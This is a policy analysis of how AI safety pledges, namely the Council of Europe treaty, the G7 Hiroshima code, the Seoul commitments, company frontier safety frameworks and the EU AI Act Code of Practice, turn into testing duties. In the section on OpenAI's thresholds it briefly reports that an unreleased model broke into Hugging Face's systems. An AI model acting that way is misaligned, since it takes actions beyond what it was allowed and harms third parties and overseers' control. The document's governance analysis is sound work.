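The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 20 countries and the EU as signatories. Albania signed most recently, on 15 June 2026. Golpayegani and colleagues found no ratifications in March 2026, but the EU ratified the convention on 15 May. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). No country has ratified the convention individually.

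The treaty is not yet in force. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, and then a wait of at least three months. The EU isn't a member state, so at least four more ratifications must follow the EU's, including three from member states. Until it takes effect, even the EU has no duties under the treaty's testing clause. A Council of Europe leaflet lists "all G7 members" among the signatories, but France, Germany and Italy have not signed separately, so this is true only if the EU's signature counts for them.

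Signatories have chosen different ways of covering private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them, while Ukraine opted for "other appropriate measures". The EU declared that it would apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act, which it had passed three months before the treaty opened for signature. The treaty did not cause the Act, and in the EU it will mostly be an international promise to keep an existing law. That promise still has some value, because weakening the Act could put the EU in breach of the treaty.

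If the treaty enters into force, its parties will report on their measures to a conference of the parties, which can make non-binding recommendations. In a dispute, the conference can only help the parties reach an amicable settlement. So a party that decided testing was never appropriate would have to explain its decision to other governments, but not to a court set up under the treaty.

### What the Hiroshima code asks for

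The Hiroshima code consists of eleven actions:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development and deployment.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment.
3. Report publicly on what systems can do, their limits and their appropriate uses.
4. Share information and report incidents to other developers, governments, civil society and academia.
5. Adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk management.
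6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders.
7. Help users identify AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, where technically feasible.
8. Prioritise research on societal, safety and security risks.
9. Prioritise systems that address problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Support international technical standards.
11. Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property.

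Under the first action, which contains the main passage on testing, developers should take appropriate measures "prior to and throughout their deployment and placement on the market", including internal testing and "independent external testing measures". They should test at several checkpoints, "in particular before deployment and placement on the market". The code therefore specifies when to test, which many later texts do not. Under the second action, developers should keep monitoring for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment, "as and when appropriate".

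Under the G7 code, developers should use test results to inform their response to risks, but no particular result obliges them to hold a model back. The closest it comes to a prohibition is in the introduction, where organisations "should not develop or deploy" systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. That sentence could stop a release if taken seriously, but the G7 didn't define "substantial" and left developers to decide whether their own models posed such risks.

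Governments have even more freedom than developers. Jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches to implementing these actions in different ways", which allows both a statute with fines and a guidance document. The G7 also asked organisations to follow the code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", so its members expected some of the code to become binding but didn't promise that it would.

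### Did the code shape the AI Act?

The boldest claim for the code's influence is in *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act told CSIS that the code had "directly inspired" some sections of the Act. Their account deserves weight because they helped draft the Act, but the paper doesn't name them, and the Japanese government, which had launched the Hiroshima process, funded the paper.

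CSIS's example is hard to use as it stands because the paper cites "Article 52" of a draft and expands GPAI as "Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence", an international initiative. In the Act, GPAI means general-purpose AI. Article 52 of the final Act covers notifying the Commission of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The sentence CSIS meant is now in Article 56(1), which requires the EU's AI Office to "encourage and facilitate the drawing up of codes of practice" while "taking into account international approaches".

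Those last words could easily refer to the Hiroshima code, but they don't name it. They also require very little, because the AI Office could take the code into account and still reject all of it.

The code can't be the origin of the Act's testing duties, because the G7 published it more than four months after Parliament had included testing in its position of June 2023. That position required developers of foundation models (models that others can adapt to many uses) to identify and reduce foreseeable risks through "design, testing and analysis", and mentioned independent experts as one way of doing so. Parliament may still have known about the Hiroshima talks, which began in May 2023.

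For anything that negotiators added late, the timing does work. Parliament and the EU's member states reached their political agreement in December 2023, and Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024. One late addition is much better evidence than the article CSIS chose. Recital 110, a paragraph in the Act's preamble, lists dangers to which "international approaches" have drawn attention. The list follows the Hiroshima code's own very closely:

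| Hiroshima code, first action | AI Act, recital 110 |
|---|---|
| Lower barriers to "weapons development, design acquisition, or use" | The same phrase, with the same missing comma after "design" |
| "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | The same phrase |
| Capacity to "control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure" | The same phrase |
| Models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" | The same phrase |
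| A chain reaction affecting "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community" | The same phrase |

Somebody copied the phrase "an entire domain activity". Two groups of lawyers might both mention cyberattacks, but they would not both come up with that wording independently.

Some of the phrases may not have originated in the code. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, an American developer's endorsement, notes that the code builds on commitments companies had made at the White House in July 2023. Those already covered barriers to weapons development, cyber capabilities, control of physical systems and self-replicating models, so EU drafters could have found much of the list there. They did not include the chain reaction, but the EU also takes part in the G7, and its own officials may have suggested that item for the code before it appeared in the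 Act.

The members of Parliament were right that some of the Act's text came from the code, or at least from its drafters. The borrowed text is a list of risks in a recital, which helps courts and regulators interpret the Act's articles but imposes no duty by itself. Something similar happened in Norvia, where the declaration supplied an odd phrase for a law that was already going to require testing.

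CSIS's main criticism of the code is that its eleven actions are "too vague for AI developers to subscribe to or implement without further specification". That's a fair description of most of them, but the passage that EU drafters copied is among the code's most specific. Vague wording may have helped the G7 agree on a code at all, but the precise parts were the ones other drafters could reuse.

The members of Parliament who spoke to CSIS wanted the G7 to develop its Hiroshima code until a company that followed it would get a "presumption of conformity" with the EU's code for general-purpose models. That would have given the G7 code legal value in Europe. Instead, the EU produced a separate Code of Practice in 2025, and following the G7 code gives a developer no such presumption.

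### The OECD's reporting framework

The G7 had promised tools for monitoring whether organisations followed its code, and it asked the OECD to build them. According to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, a pilot in mid-2024 led to an online questionnaire based on the code's eleven actions. The OECD opened it to organisations in February 2025 and published the first answers that April.

The OECD's questions cover how an organisation assesses and manages risks, secures its systems, reports on them, handles incidents, labels AI-generated content and invests in safety research. One question is how the organisation tests whether a system is fit to leave development, for instance by red-teaming. Another is how it classifies "unreasonable risks". The OECD used the word "unreasonable" in its 2019 principles and the G7 borrowed it in 2023, but neither has defined it.

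Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the organisations that reported. In September 2025 the OECD analysed reports from 20 organisations. The large technology companies generally described more developed risk assessments than the others, and tools such as watermarks were much less common outside that group. These findings rely on the organisations' own reports, and careful companies may have been more likely to submit one.

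No outsider audits the answers, so a company that red-teams every model for a month could submit much the same text as one that has only written a paragraph about red-teaming. Many of the respondents also helped to design the exercise. The task force behind the framework had 17 members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with research institutes and the safety organisation SaferAI. There is a decent argument for involving companies, since they know which questions they can answer without revealing secrets, but their involvement makes the lack of independent checks a bigger problem.

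In terms of the five stages, the framework operationalizes the code's promises on reporting but does much less for those on testing. It gives developers a form for describing their tests but doesn't specify which tests to run or what result should stop a release. A developer could complete the form while truthfully answering that it does no external testing. The answers are public, though, so a journalist or regulator can compare one company's account with another's, or with its own from a year earlier.

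### Japan's own use of the code

Japan chaired the G7 when the group produced the code, so it had more reason than most to use the code at home. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*, a 2024 study, reports that Japan integrated the Hiroshima principles for advanced AI directly into its AI Guidelines for Business. The principles are the code's companion text, with much the same eleven headings and one addition on responsible use. Their influence on the guidelines is well documented. The guidelines are more useful to a Japanese company than the principles, but they are also voluntary, so adopting them did not make the principles binding.

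In February 2024, members of Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed a stricter law for the most powerful foundation models. It would have required developers to take seven measures, including third-party vulnerability checks and disclosure of model specifications. CSIS thought the Hiroshima code could help implement these measures, but found that the measures themselves matched companies' commitments to the White House.

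Japan's parliament passed a much softer AI law in May 2025. Under the law, the government must prepare guidelines in line with international norms, and businesses are expected to cooperate with public policy. The law has no fines, doesn't require developers to test a model before release, and omits the third-party checks from the 2024 proposal. It doesn't name the Hiroshima code, though "international norms" presumably includes it.

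## What came of the pledges made at the AI summits?

The AI summits produced narrower promises than the OECD or the G7 did. Several cover only frontier models, and in one set, named companies promised to act by a deadline. This makes it easier to check who kept their promises.

### The testing institutes

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments agreed that developers of unusually powerful AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, and listed safety testing among the ways to meet it. They didn't specify which tests to run or who should receive the results. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies backed a chair's statement that gave governments a role in testing models before and after release. Six months later in Seoul, leaders acknowledged that statement in a declaration (reproduced in Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries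 attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

Britain launched an AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit, and the United States set up its own soon afterwards. Neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model, so they had only the access that companies chose to give. Companies gave little at first, and Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had still not let the British institute test their models before release.

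Access improved in August 2024, when the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that these gave the institute direct access to the companies' models to assess risks. It examined what 16 companies had disclosed by the end of 2024 and found no comparable arrangement at the other 14. In November and December 2024, the British and American institutes published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but cautioned that their time and resources had been limited.

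By September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had given government testers much deeper access, including to versions of their systems with safeguards removed and to internal details of how the safeguards worked. A tester who can see the safeguards' design can find weaknesses that an ordinary user would take months to stumble on. But these are the companies' own accounts, and the two were the first developers to sign.

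Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025, Britain's to the AI Security Institute and America's to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026 South Korea became the fourth country to sign a security partnership with OpenAI, after the United States, Britain and Japan, according to the news agency IANS (*S. Korea Forges AI Security Alliance with OpenAI*, 2026). The Korean science ministry announced joint work on a global evaluation framework and an exchange of technical information. That could lead to testing before release, but it is far from a promise to test.

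Even generous access to a model gives an institute no say over its release. When the US government wanted to stop a model in June 2026, it used export controls. Within days of Fable 5's public release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

### The network of institutes

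In the Seoul Statement of Intent, ten countries and the EU expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The steps they listed "may include" exchanging evaluations "where appropriate", so they could keep the promise without doing anything.

The AI safety institutes kept their pledge to form a network, which they launched in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. So far, the network has mainly produced a shared statement on risk assessment and a series of joint testing exercises. In the first, several institutes tested Llama 3.1, a model that Meta had already released, and compared their results. Later exercises covered more languages and then AI agents, which carry out tasks with less human supervision.

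This work is useful because two institutes can run what looks like the same test and get different scores if they prompt the model or grade its answers differently. A regulator would need to solve that problem before fining anyone over a test result. But the network can't require a developer to submit a model, and a member with good access to one company's models has no duty to share that access with other members.

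The vague wording did little harm here, probably because the people who had to act wanted to. The institutes were new and needed methods, and no company had to delay a release to cooperate.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

In Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, contains these main promises:

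- Each company will publish a safety framework focused on severe risks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France".
- It will assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- It will set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how it chose them.
- If it can't keep risks below those thresholds, it will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".
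- It will explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

The first promise is about as firm as soft law gets, with a named document and a date. The fourth is firmly worded but leaves nearly all the judgement to the company, which sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its mitigations are good enough. The fifth is so flexible that a company could meet it by truthfully stating that it had involved no outsiders.

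Another clause weakens the fourth promise further by letting companies' approaches to the commitments "evolve in the future", provided they explain the changes publicly. The promise not to deploy is one of the eight numbered paragraphs that set out those approaches, so on a literal reading a company could revise it too. A government might reply that a company may change how it keeps risk below the threshold but must still keep it there. As with the Paris Declaration of 2026, no court is responsible for choosing between the two readings.

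The signatories also affirmed eight "current best practices", from red-teaming to the use of AI on the world's greatest challenges. The commitments that companies made at the White House in 2023 cover the same eight subjects in the same order, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Evidence about how companies treated the White House commitments is therefore also relevant to the Seoul commitments.

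### Who published a framework

Four more companies signed later: the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax, the American coding start-up Magic, and the chipmaker Nvidia. The UK Government last added names to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps track of the results. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as it stood in December 2025, sorts the 20 signatories as follows:

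| Status in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something less (2) | IBM (a summary of its existing governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Published no framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

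Eight of the 20 signatories were already ten months late. They included all three from China, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out, but also companies from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and published its finished framework in August 2025.

Little had changed by June 2026 among the companies that the Future of Life Institute grades. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still had not published a framework, sixteen months after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not either, but they never signed the pledge. In November 2026, Mistral signed a second set of promises on risk management, the Paris Declaration.

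Some of the latecomers might argue that they don't make frontier models, which the commitments define as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Few of the eight companies could claim to make such models. The argument is fair when applied to the thresholds, but it is a weaker excuse for not publishing a framework, because every signatory promised to publish one. A one-page document explaining why the company posed no frontier risk would have been better than publishing nothing.

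The Seoul deadline can't explain the first frameworks. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed within months, and Google DeepMind dates the first version of its framework to 17 May 2024, four days before the companies signed. These frameworks already used dangerous-capability thresholds, so this central idea in the Seoul text probably came from the companies. METR had proposed such policies in 2023.

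The summit deadline seems to have spread a practice that the leading companies had already adopted. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit or as it opened, and that timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to the expert review that governments commissioned after Bletchley, found that at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, over half of them that year.

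### How real the thresholds are

The thresholds work through if-then commitments. A company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises particular safeguards if a model has it. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these promises had begun to matter by 2025, when several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings or said they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

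METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks. Those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had none. Nine frameworks contained conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had both. The Seoul promise covers both development and deployment, so only six of its 20 signatories had put the whole promise into a framework. METR counted whether such conditions existed and did not assess their quality.

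The thresholds for chemical and biological weapons show how much room for judgement remains. METR quotes these, among others:

| Company and level | Whom the model would help | How much help counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with basic technical backgrounds | It can "significantly help" them |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | "Meaningful" help, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
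| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Microsoft, High | Experts working on new threats, or people with a science education working on known ones | "Meaningful uplift" |

These thresholds are much more precise than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. An evaluator could test a model against OpenAI's threshold by giving some novices the model and others only older tools. But OpenAI would decide how big a difference between the groups counted as "meaningful". Companies also compare the model's help with different baselines, so the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concludes that companies drew up their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification. As a result, a company can defend a faster or wider release while claiming to meet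 safety commitments much like its competitors'.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) assessed the frameworks more systematically in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scoring all twelve on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and often left unclear who had the final say.

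Those scores are very low, but they are measured against a demanding standard that SaferAI helped to write. A company assessing a new AI model may have only a few weeks of tests to draw on, whereas nuclear engineers have decades of accident data. The comparison between companies is more informative. A framework that combined the best practices already found among the twelve companies would have scored 54% (51% in a later version of the paper), three times the median. Much of the gap therefore comes from companies not doing what at least one competitor has already shown to be possible. The scores also measure only what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than its framework requires.

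The Seoul signatories agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Anthropic, which had the highest score, has since admitted that it often can't tell whether its models have breached them. In a post on the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that fixed capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

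More precise wording alone wouldn't fix that, because a government that replaced "significantly help" with a number would still need a test that could measure it before the model was out of date.

### How companies revised their promises

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The February 2026 version dropped that pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now puts its more ambitious goals in a published roadmap and describes them as public goals that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments.

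Anthropic gave three reasons for easing its safety restrictions: ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards at the highest levels that no company could build alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. In April 2026, after readers asked for clarification, the company added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which any company can do without a written policy.

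Whether the change also broke the Seoul promise depends on the clause about evolving approaches. Anthropic explained its reasons publicly, as the clause requires. But it had promised to stop if it could not keep risks below the thresholds, with no exception for cases where competitors carried on. If a company keeps only the duty to explain itself, the promise loses most of its value.

The same rewrite tightened other parts of the policy. Anthropic now has to publish risk reports every three to six months and, in certain circumstances, submit them to outside reviewers with little or nothing redacted. Small edits can matter too. In May 2025 the company removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand, a change it called minor, and activated the ASL-3 safeguards that same month (Anthropic (2026), change log on a page last updated in May). The policy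 had reached version 3.4 by November 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*, so anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to its policy has to specify which version.

OpenAI had loosened its framework earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The change has some logic, because holding back a second dangerous model prevents less harm once the first is available. But if every company adopted the rule, the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them.

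OpenAI's thresholds got a serious test in August 2026. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and there was early evidence that another, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards at that level even while a model is still in development. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and extended its monitoring, which used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level and that it was being prepared for release with stronger safeguards.

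This is the best evidence so far that a voluntary threshold can slow a company down, but the break-in alone might have prompted the pause. OpenAI also judged its own compliance throughout. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework just as a model reached its top level. OpenAI's stated plans suggest the rewrite could make the rules stricter, but a threshold that a company can change when a model reaches it gives outsiders less assurance than a fixed one.

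Google DeepMind has mostly added requirements. In April 2026 it introduced "tracked capability levels", which trigger assessment and mitigation before a model reaches one of the critical levels (Google DeepMind 2025, in an update to its post on the previous version). It also raised its security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced criminals, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless counts Google DeepMind, with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, among four leading companies that have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. These findings are compatible, since a company may monitor danger more closely while committing to less in response.

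Laws in the EU, California and New York now require frameworks of this kind, and some companies have responded by writing two. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May explaining how it meets the legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them. Separating the two gives regulators a clearer document to enforce, but lets a company loosen the voluntary one without changing its legal duties.

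### The governments' own thresholds

In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU also promised to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which frontier AI risks would be severe without mitigation. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the Paris summit. China, which had signed the declaration at Bletchley, did not join them.

The ministers never agreed on a set of thresholds. Leaders adopted none in Paris in February 2025, and the Call for Control included none in September 2026. The ministers did not break a promise, because they had only stated an ambition to develop proposals. But their failure left the companies' commitments incomplete. Under the Seoul text, companies' thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that their home governments have joined, and governments had not agreed on any thresholds.

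The Paris statement contained no new pledge on testing. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", but left out the earlier language on testing. Most of the text covers access, sustainability, jobs and cooperation.

Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's statement, apparently for different reasons. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. In his speech at the summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. If we take the British explanation at face value, Britain refused because the text was too vague and weak, and a stronger one would hardly have won over Vance.

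A wider group, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. It supported secure, trustworthy and robust AI and a set of voluntary initiatives, but included no commitment to test frontier models before release. On testing, it went no further than the earlier declaration that the United States and Britain had rejected. The wider membership alone does not explain this, because the hosts had also chosen to focus the summit on AI's benefits and its uses in development.

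### The complaint against Google

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge and setting a dangerous precedent, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its safety documentation only weeks later, and the first version gave little detail. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that outside testers, among them Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

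The parliamentarians complained mainly about what Google had published and when, while Google responded mainly to the question of whether anyone had tested the model. Google also did not say whether the outside testers had finished before the public got access, which matters if testing is meant to inform the decision to release.

Google had the stronger argument about the pledge's wording. Signatories must "publicly report" what their models can do and where they fall short, and explain how outsiders are involved, but the text sets no deadline for either. A report published a month after the model fits this wording, even if it is too late to help anyone decide whether to use the model in that month. The parliamentarians had a better argument about the pledge's purpose, but nobody had the authority to rule on it. Adding "before release" to the reporting promise would have settled most of the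 dispute.

### Scoring the White House list

The best systematic check on such promises is Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the text, and looked for public evidence from each of 16 companies. The indicators included whether a company had done external red-teaming and whether it shared information with the government.

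The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%, although Apple had signed a year after the first companies. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the trained parameters that someone would need to steal to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper gives 23% elsewhere, but the individual scores it reports average 17%.) The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because companies without models that generate them got the points automatically.

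A large limitation of the study, which its researchers acknowledge, is that it scored only what companies had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024, and most of the commitments didn't require disclosure. A company with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would score the same as a company with almost no security. The 17% therefore doesn't measure how secure the weights were, but it does show how little an outsider could verify, which is itself a problem for a public promise.

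Vague wording also made the scoring harder. Two researchers scored each case independently and agreed 76% of the time, and they named the ambiguity of the commitments as a main source of disagreement. Companies had promised, for example, to "empower" their trust and safety teams. If two people applying the same rubric can't agree whether a company has done that, the company can easily claim that it has.

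### Where each pledge ended up

The last column gives the furthest stage that each pledge, or a close equivalent, has reached. If a law imposes a similar duty, the pledge didn't necessarily cause it.

| Pledge | Wording | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023: developers are responsible for safety, including through testing | Flexible: no tests, dates or recipient | Operationalized through the institutes' voluntary tests |
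| Bletchley chair's statement, 2023: governments take part in testing before and after release | Flexible: no right of access | Operationalized for some companies, on terms they agree to |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, 2024: build an international network | Flexible: a "shared ambition" | Operationalized: network founded and joint tests published |
| Seoul ministers, 2024: propose risk thresholds before the Paris summit | Firm date, flexible duty | Stated: no agreed thresholds followed |
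| Seoul companies, 2024: publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Firm | Operationalized by 12 of 20 signatories by December 2025; similar duties now legally required in some places |
| Seoul companies, 2024: set thresholds for intolerable risk | Firm duty, flexible content | Operationalized in 9 of the 12 frameworks, mostly in qualitative terms |
| Seoul companies, 2024: do not develop or deploy if risk stays above the threshold | Firm, but each company judges itself | Operationalized for both development and deployment in 6 frameworks by December 2025; leading companies have since weakened their pause pledges |
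| Seoul companies, 2024: explain how outsiders are involved in assessing risk | Flexible: "if at all", with no deadline | Operationalized unevenly; disputed in Google's case |
| Paris statement, 2025 | No new testing pledge | Earlier commitments cited, testing language dropped |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | No pledge to test before release | Testing language still absent |

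## How did the EU turn general safety language into enforceable testing duties?

The EU had already written testing into law by the time the Paris summit left it out of its statement. The AI Act's duties for the most capable models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The rules become more specific in steps, from a broad aim in the Act down to a document that each company writes for itself. Every step leaves someone some discretion, and it is still mostly the company that decides how much risk is acceptable.

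### From a broad aim to a duty to test

Article 1 of the Act lists its purposes, including "a high level of protection of health, safety, fundamental rights". This wording is about as vague as the OECD's "unreasonable" risk, and it provides no standard for judging whether a developer has tested its model properly.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act places the testing duty on providers, the companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, but only if the model carries systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* links that risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models.

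Under Article 55, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, these providers "shall" evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must conduct and document adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model.

The testing clause uses the firm term "shall" and has no "as appropriate" to soften it. But the article doesn't specify which dangers to test for, whether to involve outside testers, or what result should stop a launch. "State of the art" is also a flexible term, since a good test can be out of date within months. The timing is a little clearer because recital 114 mentions evaluations "in particular prior to" a model's first placing on the market, though a recital imposes no duty.

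### What the Code of Practice adds

Under Article 56, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising these models, encourages codes of practice that fill in the details. Under the same article, the Commission could issue "common rules" itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. This gave companies a reason to cooperate, because stalling the drafting might have left them with rules they liked even less.

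Independent experts wrote the Code in a process open to companies and other interested groups, and it was published on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. As adopted in 2024, Article 56 also let the Commission give an approved code "a general validity within the Union", according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. The Commission still describes the Code as voluntary.

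Only one of the Code of Practice's three chapters, Safety and Security, deals with Article 55. The table below compares the chapter with the article, based on the plain-language summary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

| Duty in Article 55 | What the Code adds | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools | Lighter tests at set points during development, and fuller ones before release, using methods such as benchmarks, adversarial tests and simulations | Which methods suit each risk, and where the trigger points fall |
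| Assess systemic risks | A list of risks that every signatory must consider, and a process for finding others | Whether to estimate a risk in numbers or in words |
| Mitigate systemic risks | A rule against going ahead unless the risks are acceptable | What counts as acceptable |
| Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Deadlines that depend on severity, such as two days for incidents affecting critical infrastructure | How severe an incident is, at least at first |

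The method works best for the incident deadlines, because a two-day limit is much harder to dispute than a requirement to report without "undue" delay.

The rule on acceptable risk is less of an advance. Each signatory writes its own framework, which must include safety margins in case the tests missed something and measurable risk tiers, at least one of which has not yet been reached. If the risks are too high, the signatory must act, for instance by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then reassess the model. This is very close to what companies promised in Seoul, and it has the same gap, because each company defines "acceptable" for itself.

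However, the company now has to justify its definition to a regulator. It must confirm its framework at least two weeks before launch and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Before release, it also submits a report on the model's tests, safeguards and any external evaluations. The AI Office reads these documents, but the company can launch without its approval. If officials think the company has set its limits too high, they have to open an inquiry and make the case themselves.

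The Code calls for less public disclosure than the Seoul text. In Seoul, companies promised to publish their frameworks, but the Code requires them to publish summaries only when needed to reduce risk. Mistral signed the Code but had published no framework by June 2026. If one of its models carries systemic risk, the AI Office should have a Mistral framework that the public has not seen.

### Independent external evaluation, from draft to final text

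In 2023 the European Parliament suggested independent experts as one way of testing foundation models. The testing clause of Article 55 doesn't mention them, and Recital 114 mentions them only as an option: adversarial testing can happen "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Testing done entirely by a company's own staff would be consistent with that wording.

The Code's drafters published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the third contained a separate commitment on independent external assessors. Companies would obtain outside assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, before releasing a model, unless it was sufficiently safe. This reversed the recital's default, because a company would need a reason to skip outside testing.

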